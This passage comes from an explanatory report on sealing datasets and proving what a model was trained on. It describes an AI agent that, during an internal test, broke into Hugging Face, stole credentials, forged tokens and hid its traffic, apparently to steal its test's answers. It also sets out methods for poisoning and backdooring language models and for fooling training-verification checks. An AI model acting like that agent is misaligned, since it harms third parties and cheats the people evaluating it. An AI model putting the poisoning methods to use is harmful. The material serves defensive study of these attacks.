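Hugging Face followed this on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent belonged to OpenAI and was taking an internal test of its hacking skills. The malicious dataset attacked the loading program in two ways. It used a feature of HDF5, a scientific file format, to make the program return local files, including passwords and access tokens. It also hid commands in a template, a text with blanks for a program to fill in, and the program ran them. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) adds that the program's list of permitted web addresses blocked an earlier attempt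 but didn't apply to local files.

Integrity checks would not have kept the intruder out. The malicious dataset was exactly what its uploader had published, so its digest would have matched and a signature from the uploader would have been valid. A private company can refuse datasets from strangers, but a public hub has to process them, so it needs to use isolated machines that hold no valuable passwords.

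The evidence against tampering is strongest for Hugging Face's software. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) matched their expected digests. The intruder gained write access to source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. For the internal database behind the dataset service, Delinea cites an audit log that shows reads but no writes from the compromised machines.

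For public datasets, noze's summary doesn't mention any comparison of digests. It repeats the company's finding that they were unaffected, apart from five customer datasets that the intruder read. That finding seems to rest on logs, which have limits here. The intruder had stolen a key for issuing valid identity tokens, so a forged request could look genuine. Delinea says the intruder was seen using the forged tokens only to read the intruder's own datasets. The intruder also disguised its traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encoding.

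Still, the statement is probably true. Hugging Face believed that the agent broke in to steal the solutions to its test, which it could do without changing other people's training data. Delinea also notes that the agent issued all its destructive cloud commands with a setting that only simulates the action, as Fortune (2026) explains.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised change does not show that the intruder had no write access. It also lists the company's later corrections, up to 30 July, which concern the length of the attack, the description of the five datasets and the role of outside parties, but do not withdraw the statement about tampering. However, noze, writing about the July timeline, pointed out that no outside forensic team had confirmed the company's account.

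A user with a pinned digest could check the dataset independently. Suppose the road-sign company had saved the SHA-256 digest of its manifest on 1 July, ten days before the intruder reached Hugging Face's production systems. After the breach, it could download the dataset again and check every file to see whether the hub was serving the same data as before. This wouldn't show what the hub had served on 12 July, so the company would have to check the copy used by any job that downloaded the data that day. It also couldn't use this method for datasets for which it had no digest.

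Without an earlier digest, the company would have to get one elsewhere, perhaps from a manifest on the lab's website or another user's old copy. The hub's change history would be weaker evidence, since it comes from the same servers the intruder had entered. If the company computed its first digest on 20 July, that digest would match the data as it was that day, even if someone had already altered it.

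The disclosure also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Dataset owners had particular reason to do so, because anyone holding a stolen token with write permission could wait a few months and then upload a change under the owner's name.

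## Showing that a model was trained on the sealed data

Suppose a carmaker buys the company's sign recogniser. The company hands over the model, the lab's signed manifest for release 3 and a statement that it trained the model on that release. The carmaker can verify the manifest and the digest of the model file, but neither check shows which data the model was trained on. The company could have trained it on release 1, or on release 3 plus 5,000 pictures from elsewhere, and the seal would be the same.

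Testing the model doesn't show whether it was trained on the sealed data. In one experiment for *OVIG*, the scheme for verifying outsourced training runs, a dishonest trainer tried to make an image classifier commit ten chosen mistakes. All ten attempts succeeded, while the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent. The carmaker therefore needs evidence about the training run.

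### What the record of a run must contain

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch. It then changes the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. A useful record has to fix everything that affects the result:

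| Item | What can go wrong if the record leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Root of the dataset | The company trains on other data |
| Initial weights | The company starts from a model that has already learned from other data |
| Order of the batches | The company skips some records, repeats others or picks a harmful order |
| Code and settings | The loading code changes labels after the digest check |
| Random seeds | Nobody can repeat the random choices, so a rerun proves little |
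| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Nobody can check part of the run without repeating all of it |
| Final weights | The company records an honest run and delivers a different model |

### Attacks that only change the order

A toy model with one weight shows why order matters. The weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. If the examples come in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, the weight ends at 0.75. If the same examples come in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, it ends at about 0.19.

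Real training uses much smaller steps and a random order, so these effects mostly cancel out. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) prevented this by grouping unaltered examples into batches whose gradients resembled those of poisoned data. This let them stop a model from learning or teach it behaviour they chose.

A company can produce a bad model by choosing the order of the training records, even if every record matches the seal. Recording the order doesn't prevent this attack, because a carmaker who repeats the run in the same order gets the same bad model. The company should not choose the order. It can commit to the dataset, code and initial weights first, and then take the shuffling seed from a public source of random numbers that nobody could have predicted.

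### Hash trees over the whole run

In Berghoff's scheme, the hash tree covers the initial weights as well as the data, their order and the settings, and the company signs its root. For a complete check, the carmaker then takes four steps:

1. It verifies the signature on the root.
2. It hashes the record of the run and compares the result with the root.
3. It hashes the training examples and compares them with the digests in the record.
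4. It repeats the training from the initial weights and compares the result with the delivered model.

This check exposes any false statement about the data, but the carmaker needs the entire dataset and about as much computing power as the company used for its final training run.

For a cheaper, partial check, the company adds checkpoints to the tree. The carmaker picks some of the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints at random, gets the data for those stretches and repeats only them. If the run has m stretches, the company has falsified a of them and the carmaker checks v, the company escapes with a probability of about

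e^(−av/m)

If 5 of the 2,500 stretches are false and the carmaker checks 50, the chance that it misses all 5 is about 90 per cent. The formula works only while v, the number of checks, is a small share of m, the number of stretches. An exact calculation shows that the carmaker would have to repeat about 1,500 stretches, or 60 per cent of the training, to reduce that chance to 1 per cent.

Berghoff also describes a stronger attack, in which the company lies about the number of training steps. It might report 100 steps between two checkpoints when it ran 10,000, all on poisoned data. The carmaker could detect the lie only by repeating the training between those two checkpoints. It could focus on stretches where the weights change by an unusually large amount, but the company can also falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to make the change look gradual.

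The checkpoints also need storage space. For a network with about 134 million weights, Berghoff estimates up to 1 gigabyte per checkpoint, or 2 gigabytes if the training method keeps extra numbers for each weight. At 2 gigabytes each, the 2,500 checkpoints in the example could take up 5 terabytes.

The scheme also works only if repeating a step gives exactly the same weights. Computers round after every addition, and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. An honest rerun therefore often gives weights that differ in the last few digits, which is enough to make their digests completely different.

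### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer logs checkpoints and the batches used between them. A verifier with the data and the log reruns some of the training steps and measures the distance between its own weights and the logged ones. The steps pass if the distance is below a limit that allows for rounding.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later researchers constructed logs that pass this check and take less computation than honest training. In one such attack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) slightly alter training examples until a training step on them leads from one invented checkpoint to the next. A verifier who accepts only a dataset sealed beforehand should be able to stop this attack, because the altered examples have different digests from the originals.

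The seal doesn't help if the trainer uses the tolerance itself to change the model. *OVIG* tests this with a trainer who adds a small push towards a wrong answer to each gradient, making the push as large as the verifier will accept. The table shows how often the model then gave the wrong answer when the verifier measured the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning:

| Model | Checkpoint after every step | Every 100 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
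|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Saving fewer checkpoints makes the log small enough to be practical, but it also gives the attacker more freedom. With OVIG's own check, the attack never succeeded at any of the checkpoint intervals tested.

### Comparing gradients in OVIG

OVIG is meant for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on their own data. It works as follows:

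1. The customer publishes the Merkle roots of the initial model and the dataset on a blockchain, together with the settings, seeds and batch order.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals. It then publishes the root of all the saved states and the root of the final model.
3. A random number that becomes available only after that decides which intervals to check.
4. Each member of a committee reruns those intervals from the saved starting states. At the end of each one, the member computes two gradients on the same batch, one with the weights from the rerun and one with the weights that the provider claimed.
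5. The member compares the differences between the two gradients with those that honest reruns on different hardware produce.

Each interval starts where the previous one ended. The first saved state must match the customer's initial model and the last must match the delivered model, so the provider can't record one run and deliver the result of another.

*OVIG* compares gradients because common training operations, such as capping large updates, can hide a deviation in the weights. It compares whole distributions of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few numbers. It sets its limits using honest runs on ten types of graphics processor (nine NVIDIA, one AMD), with a safety factor of three.

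In the tests, the check rejected every tampered interval that the committee opened, even when the provider had changed only one token of the input. It rejected few honest intervals, but the rate reached 1.1 per cent when the limits came from a different dataset. At that rate, an honest provider facing 25 checks would fail at least one about 24 per cent of the time (1 − 0.989²⁵), and one failure is enough to withhold its payment. The customer should therefore set the limits with the dataset that the provider will use.

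Checking 5 per cent of a million-step run with a committee of five increased the computation by 14.3 per cent. The evidence took up 46 gibibytes with a state saved every 2,000 steps, compared with about 91 tebibytes with a state saved at every step. These figures are for training a single layer of about 25 million weights in a model with 4 billion, so training all the weights would require much more storage.

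The main weakness is that the committee opens only 25 of the 500 intervals, so a provider that tampers with one has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. OVIG relies on a deposit, about $493 in this example, that the provider loses if caught. That may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but not one who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. By OVIG's formula, if the backdoor is worth $100,000 to the provider, the deposit would have to be about $2.1 million (0.95 × 100,000 / 0.045). The committee also needs an honest majority and access to the training data.

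### Spot checks in SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for researchers who need to experiment before settling on a training procedure. After experimenting freely, the researcher posts a full description of one candidate run to a shared ledger and trains the model. A second researcher trains a reference model from the same description and applies two kinds of check.

The statistical check uses summaries of the gradients that the trainer reports after each batch. It works well against sign flipping, in which someone reverses the sign of a share s of the numbers in each gradient. This leaves their sizes unchanged but multiplies their average by 1 − 2s, so a measure based on the square of the average is multiplied by (1 − 2s)². If s is 30 per cent, the measure falls to 16 per cent of its normal value. But a cheat can copy the summaries from honest training, and none of the statistical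 detectors in the study could reliably detect such a run.

The spot check is meant to catch fabricated runs. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps and records a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each epoch (a full pass over the data). The verifier reruns ten segments chosen at random. By the same formula as for sampled records, if the trainer fabricated 10 per cent of the run, a verifier who checks ten segments will miss the fabrication up to 35 per cent of the time, and one who checks 29 will miss it less than 5 per cent of the time.

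In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues carried out 1,620 training runs on three kinds of small network. The two checks together rejected every run with flipped signs or poisoned labels. They accepted 31 to 47 per cent of runs that were 10 per cent fabricated, but none that were half fabricated. They rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for one kind of network and none for the other two. The F1 scores, which combine missed cheats and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1, were 0.906, 0.966 and 0.976.

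The spot check accounted for most of this accuracy and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier has to train the reference model. For a verifier who already has the data, the spot check alone seems the better choice.

The protocol still has gaps. It doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a trainer can commit to one run and submit a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest comparing the digest at the end of each segment with the one at the start of the next. If the verifier reveals its picks one epoch at a time, the trainer can safely fabricate everything after the tenth epoch. The chance of catching a trainer that tampers with only one segment was between 1.5 and 12 per cent in these runs.

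### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies random reruns to much larger models. A program on the trainer's machine records every update in a signed hash chain. Each entry contains a digest of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The program also reruns about 1 per cent of the updates while training continues, so the trainer doesn't have to keep thousands of full checkpoints.

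To compute a fingerprint, the program multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix and hashes the result. Changes that leave the fingerprint intact must be spread over many weights, which makes them easier to detect in a rerun. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. Because the chain covers every batch, it can also help show that the trainer did not use a particular record.

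In smaller-scale tests, Liu and Sharma detected harmful amounts of altered data almost every time, but they had spread the alterations evenly over the run. If a trainer puts 250 undeclared records into 250 different updates, rerunning 1 per cent of updates has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one record, but that chance falls to 22 per cent if the trainer packs them into 25 updates.

The practical version also requires the carmaker to trust a program that runs on the company's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or modify it. That may be enough for the public leaderboard they built for researchers, but a company with a lot of money at stake could hire someone to reverse-engineer the program.

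### Testing what the model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. The trainer hands over checkpoints and the data in the claimed order. The verifier measures each checkpoint's error on the batches that supposedly came just before it and compares this with its error on other data. If the model does no better on the supposedly recent batches, it probably didn't train on them at that point.

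Testing whether a model has memorized the sealed data takes much less computation than repeating the training, because the verifier only has to run the model. But the test can't reliably detect extra data. A model trained on the lab's 400,000 photographs and 250 poisoned ones will still show memorization of the 400,000. Liu and Sharma found low detection rates for such additions.

*OVIG* includes a version of this memory test in its comparison. With this test, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 86 per cent of the time, exactly as often as with no check. The comparison recreated only the memory test, so it doesn't show how Choi and colleagues' full procedure would perform. Still, the memory test alone is better at catching a company that never used the lab's data than one that added to that data.

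### Hardware that vouches for the run

A trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area in which MammothDP trains its models, can also produce evidence for outsiders. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains the mechanism, called attestation: a remote party can confirm that a particular program, identified by its digest, is running inside genuine protected hardware. For the road-sign model, this could work as follows:

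1. The chip hashes the training program as it loads.
2. The program hashes the photographs and labels as it reads them, and stops if they don't match the lab's root.
3. It trains the model and hashes the final weights.
4. The chip signs a report containing the digest of the program, the root of the dataset and the digest of the weights.
5. The carmaker verifies the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the three values with the ones it expects.

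The carmaker doesn't need to see the photographs or repeat any training, but it does need to review the program's source code, because the chip would also attest to a program that swaps two labels after checking them.

Most widely available protected environments run on the main processor, which is too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* keeps the model's state and the random numbers in the protected environment and sends the heavy computation to an ordinary graphics processor. The protected program then recomputes a random sample of the results, so the guarantee again depends on sampling.

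*PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that extends attestation to graphics processors and large generative models. The system tracks the data with multiset hashes. Like a lattice hash without positions, these ignore order, so the attested program has to set the order another way.

Attestation can't be trusted if someone breaks the hardware's security. The company has the machine in its own building, which makes physical attacks much easier. The paper *TEE.fail* describes one that intercepts traffic between the processor and its memory. Anyone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign a report for training that never took place. The carmaker can reduce this risk by requiring training to take place in a data centre that the company doesn't control.

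### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), anyone who can produce a valid proof of training must know a dataset and a model that the stated algorithm produces from it. The proof reveals nothing about either beyond their commitments, values that fix their contents much as a digest does. To check the training, the carmaker needs only the commitments, the public description of the algorithm and the proof.

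The company converts the training computation into equations between whole numbers and represents each large table of numbers as a polynomial. The verifier checks the equations at random points. If the company has made a false claim, the two sides of an equation are different polynomials and almost never agree at a random point, since each coordinate has about 2²⁵⁴ possible values in a typical system. For functions that don't fit into such equations, the company uses lookup tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

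*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first such proof for deep learning. Liu and Sharma say it takes less than a second per update for a network of 10 million weights. A later system, Kaizen, combines many updates into one short proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image network.

As of late 2026, the largest models with a published zero-knowledge proof of training steps appear to be two language models with 13 billion weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the forward pass, the gradient computation and the weight update, but only for fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

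Their timings are for one training step on a single example. For the slower of the two models, OPT-13B, computing the proof took 249 seconds and preparing the commitments took another 554, while verification took less than 4 seconds. At about 13 minutes per step, 10,000 steps would take the same graphics processor about 93 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 seconds per step for small LoRA matrices and a final proof of 4.1 megabytes for the whole run. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about two days.

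The proof also has to be about the right dataset. These systems use their own kind of commitment, and even a perfect proof about an unknown commitment doesn't show that the model was trained on the lab's release. Either the company has to prove that the committed records are the ones under the lab's Merkle root, or the lab has to publish a suitable commitment when it seals the data.

Buyers should check exactly what a proof shows. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from audits that certify only some property of the training or of the finished model. Liang and colleagues' "proof of training" is an audit, despite its title. The company commits to its weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the company proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long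 the training lasted. The proof doesn't show which data the company used to train the model.

### Choosing a method

A sign recogniser is a fairly small model, so a carmaker with access to the photographs can repeat the whole training run and compare the gradients, allowing for rounding differences. This is expensive but makes it very hard for the company that trained the model to cheat. If that company can't share the data, attested hardware is the most practical choice for now, and zero-knowledge proofs are becoming realistic for short fine-tuning runs. For models that take months to train, rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training can make large-scale cheating risky, but none of these methods has yet reliably and affordably caught a change confined to a few steps.

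| Method | What it shows | Who can check it | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun from a signed hash tree | The recorded data and procedure produce the delivered weights | Anyone with the data and enough computing power | Berghoff gives a design without experiments |
| Random reruns with gradient comparison (*OVIG*) | The checked intervals follow the agreed training within a tolerance | A committee with the data and an honest majority | One layer of a 4-billion-weight model |
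| Random reruns with a reference model (Nguyen and colleagues) | The trainer probably didn't fabricate a large part of the run | A researcher who has the data and trains a reference model | 500,000 weights |
| Signed record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | The recorded batches probably account for the training | Anyone who trusts the recording program | 2 billion weights |
| Memory test | The model saw the claimed data at about the claimed time | Anyone with the data and checkpoints | 4 billion weights in OVIG's comparison, where it didn't stop the attack |
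| Attested hardware | A known program read the sealed data and produced these weights | Anyone who trusts the chip and has reviewed the program | Generative models on combined main and graphics processors (*PAL*M*) |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Each proved step follows from the committed data and weights | Anyone with the proof and the commitments | Single LoRA steps on 13-billion-weight models (Liao and colleagues) |

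## What a valid seal cannot show

Even if the company proves that it trained its recogniser on release 3, the carmaker may still get a bad model, because the data in release 3 may already have been harmful when it was sealed. Checking the seal shows only whether the data has changed since then.

### The same result for clean and poisoned data

The check passes if the copy that the company checks later has the same hash as the dataset had when it was sealed. Barring a collision, this means the two are identical. If the dataset was already poisoned when it was sealed, the copy contains the same poison and passes just as clean data would.

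Suppose the company estimates a 3 per cent chance that someone poisoned the dataset before sealing and, independently, a 2 per cent chance that someone tampered with it afterwards. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9 per cent. A successful check removes the second risk but leaves the first at 3 per cent, and a longer digest, a second signature or more checks won't lower it.

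Berghoff acknowledges this limit in his scheme for sealing training runs and says that finding malicious examples in the data needs separate methods.

### Bad edits in Wikipedia snapshots

English Wikipedia supplied more than 75 per cent of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, and developers still use Wikipedia widely. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers download an official snapshot. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, English Wikipedia produced a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month.

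Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, often within minutes. But if the snapshot program copies an article before the revert, the bad edit stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for deliberately timing a malicious edit this way. The program worked through the articles in a regular order, and they could predict to within about an hour when it would reach a given one. They made no edits themselves, but in 18 months of edit history they found that about 32 per cent of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

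From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles in a snapshot. They are cautious about timing, counting an edit only if it would have been made before the earliest time the program might have copied the article, and allowing for reverts until the latest such time. They also give the attacker only one attempt per article. But they assume that Wikipedia neither limits the number of edits nor blocks the attacker, and they use the timing that worked best in hindsight. They expect such obstacles to keep a real attacker below 6.5 per cent. The NSA repeats the figure in its guidance without these conditions.

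Of the 35 Wikipedias in other languages that the researchers analysed, 22 were easier targets than the English one, with a median estimate of 8.2 per cent and a maximum of 25.3. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Training sets in other languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

A signature on the snapshot wouldn't help, because Wikipedia would be signing the bad edits along with everything else. The snapshot process itself has to change, and Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to do this:

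- **Random order:** Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, so about nine in ten bad edits made at a random time would miss the snapshot.
- **Delay:** Wikipedia could make a first copy, wait, apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and only then release it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

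The delay seems better, because random order protects less against someone who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts. Neither works well for articles that few people watch, or for subtle edits that look correct to a moderator. The researchers reported the problem to Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, which acknowledged it.

A company that downloads snapshots can also apply the delay itself. It can wait a week, check each article's history, and drop or correct any article if a moderator has since reverted the version in the snapshot.

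### How many poisoned documents are enough

These edits would matter less if a model learned from poisoned text only when it made up a large share of the training data. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

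Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

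The backdoor was simple: the model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. By comparison, Souly and colleagues calculate that 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical collection of training text.

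They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the model still did about as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tests.

These experiments cast doubt on the NSA's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Mixing in more clean data barely helped. Training on clean data after the poisoned examples did weaken the language-switching backdoor, though slowly and by varying amounts.

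The study's largest model was small by current standards, and writing gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant. The researchers also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, rather than writing enough of them.

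### Later results on post-training

Experiments on post-training in 2026 had mixed results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They then trained the model on clean pairs of better and worse answers, a common next step called direct preference optimisation, and the backdoor stopped working.

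*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned pretraining data to plant a backdoor in models that would later carry out computer commands. With one of two poison designs, the backdoor survived three stages of post-training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The other design produced a much weaker backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed the bad behaviour in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and their general abilities didn't suffer.

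However, poison made up 0.1 per cent of that training data, roughly 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Nobody seems to have shown that 250 documents can plant a complex behaviour that survives post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the 2025 result doesn't prove such an attack could teach a frontier model to steal data. A company deciding what to screen is still safer assuming that a few hundred documents can matter.

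### A dishonest or deceived labeller

People inside the labelling process can do damage with even fewer records than Wikipedia's vandals, who are outsiders. In his study of vehicle recordings, Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars and trained a small classifier on the altered data. The classifier mistook 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

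Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack here because trucks make up only 2.7 per cent of the recordings. Even if the model misreads every truck, overall accuracy falls by at most 2.7 percentage points. In general, errors on a class that makes up a share β of the test data can lower overall accuracy by at most β. The rarest classes, which may be the most important for safety, are therefore the easiest to attack unnoticed. Measuring accuracy for each class separately solves this problem.

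Dahme's exact figures should be treated with caution. If the clean model recognised most trucks, misreading 95.7 per cent of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but he reports no loss. He also reports flipping 192 truck labels in his largest test, although the training set had only about 182 trucks. The 48 wrong labels covered about a quarter of those trucks, so the result doesn't show that 48 would be enough for a common class. Dahme tested one small model, and the study is a preprint by a single author at a venture capital firm.

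In a second attack, Dahme also stamped a small mark on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks as a backdoor trigger. The model misread 94.87 per cent of trucks both with and without the mark, so the trigger added nothing. Based on these results, measuring accuracy by class would have caught the attack, because the model failed on unmarked trucks too, though Dahme claims the opposite in his table of defences. He would be right about a backdoor that works only when the trigger is present.

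Whether an earlier seal would have caught these attacks depends on who made the change and when. Dahme assumes an attacker who can write to any unsigned stage of the pipeline, which allows several cases:

| How the poison gets in | Seal that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the label file after the labeller has finished | A seal that the labeller signed when submitting the labels |
| The labeller enters "car" for a truck | None, because no correct version ever existed |
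| Someone stamps the mark on finished spectrograms | Digests that the conversion program computed as it produced them |
| Someone changes the conversion program so that it adds the mark | A seal on the original program, or a repeat of the conversion from sealed recordings with a clean copy |
| A contributor sends a recording that already produces the mark | None |

An honest signer can cause the same problem as a dishonest one. Suppose a road-sign curator reviews 200 contributed photographs on a computer that an intruder controls. The screen shows her the right labels while the file contains the wrong ones, and she signs the file. Or she may trust a contractor and sign 50,000 labels without looking at them. Both signatures are valid, but neither shows that she checked the data she signed.

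The lab can reduce this risk by having two people label each photograph without seeing each other's answers, and having a third settle any disagreement. A single dishonest labeller then can't change a label without being noticed. The two have to work from separate accounts, and preferably for separate contractors, or one stolen password may control both answers.

### Traits that no reader can see

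With wrong labels, a careful person can at least look at a picture and find the mistake. That may not be possible with data that another model has generated. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

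1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it answers "cat" more often than before.

A file of these numbers doesn't mention cats, so a reader or a keyword filter would find nothing to remove. *Mechanist* (2026) describes filtering as a normal part of such experiments, with researchers discarding any examples that might be related in meaning to the trait. If a supplier sealed the numbers, every digest would match, and the supplier might not know about the preference either.

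Later work suggests the effect is real but unreliable. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices. The effect was strongest at a medium matrix size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Some preferences didn't transfer at all.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time before training. Afterwards, it named them 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their title may overstate this, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service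 trains models.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, though that paper cites newer work in which broader questions allowed transfer between different models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's known preference could miss what the student has learned.

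Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences such as favourite animals, so they are weak evidence that someone could plant a dangerous behaviour this way. But a company can easily take the precaution of asking which model generated the data and with what instructions, and it should be especially careful if that model shares an origin with the one it is training. This information has to come from a provenance record, because the data don't reveal it.

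### What early sealing still achieves

Early seals can't rule out any of these routes completely, but they leave an attacker less time and make the damage easier to trace. Suppose a volunteer uploads a photograph on 1 March, a labeller labels it on 10 March and the lab freezes the release on 1 June. If the lab seals only the release, anyone with access has 92 days to change the photograph unnoticed. Suppose instead that the lab hashes each upload on arrival, each labeller signs a batch at the end of the day, and the lab compares the final release with these earlier seals. The photograph is then exposed for seconds and the label for hours.

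Berghoff suggests protecting sensor data from transmission through to the finished training set. A camera that signs its own pictures would prevent people from swapping them later. But it would still sign a genuine photograph of a stop sign that someone had put a misleading sticker on.

Signatures at each stage also show whose work to review first. If one labeller's key signed all 40 wrong labels the lab has found, the search narrows from 400,000 photographs to perhaps 6,000, even if someone stole the key.

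Perhaps most usefully, a seal preserves evidence. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. That advantage depends on the data staying the same. Without a seal, an attacker with access could remove the bad records after a model had trained on them, and investigators would find a clean dataset. A sealed copy lets them search in 2028 for a kind of poison nobody knew about in 2026, then publish a new version without it.

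### Provenance, screening and testing

Finding poisoned data requires methods other than checking the seal. Provenance records help the lab decide where to look, for example at a contributor who joined last week or at text generated by a model whose instructions are unknown. They are less useful when a trusted source passes on bad data. An accurate record for a vandalised Wikipedia article would list the source, date and snapshot, and nothing in it would look suspicious.

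Content screening examines the records themselves. The NSA recommends looking for statistical outliers, removing near-duplicates and checking facts against other sources. For general web crawls, where nobody moderates the pages, it adopts Carlini and colleagues' suggestion to trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then need to poison many sites, but the rule would also discard most rare material.

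Screening is good at finding crude poison. The documents in the 250-document study contained long runs of random tokens, which even a simple filter should catch. Screening is much weaker against poison that looks ordinary. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a response to a certain prompt without including that response in the training text, so a search for the bad response would find nothing. Berghoff judged in 2020 that detection methods based on grouping similar examples worked in some circumstances but weren't yet reliable against sophisticated attacks. In 2025, NSA still described filtering as best-effort and didn't prescribe a method.

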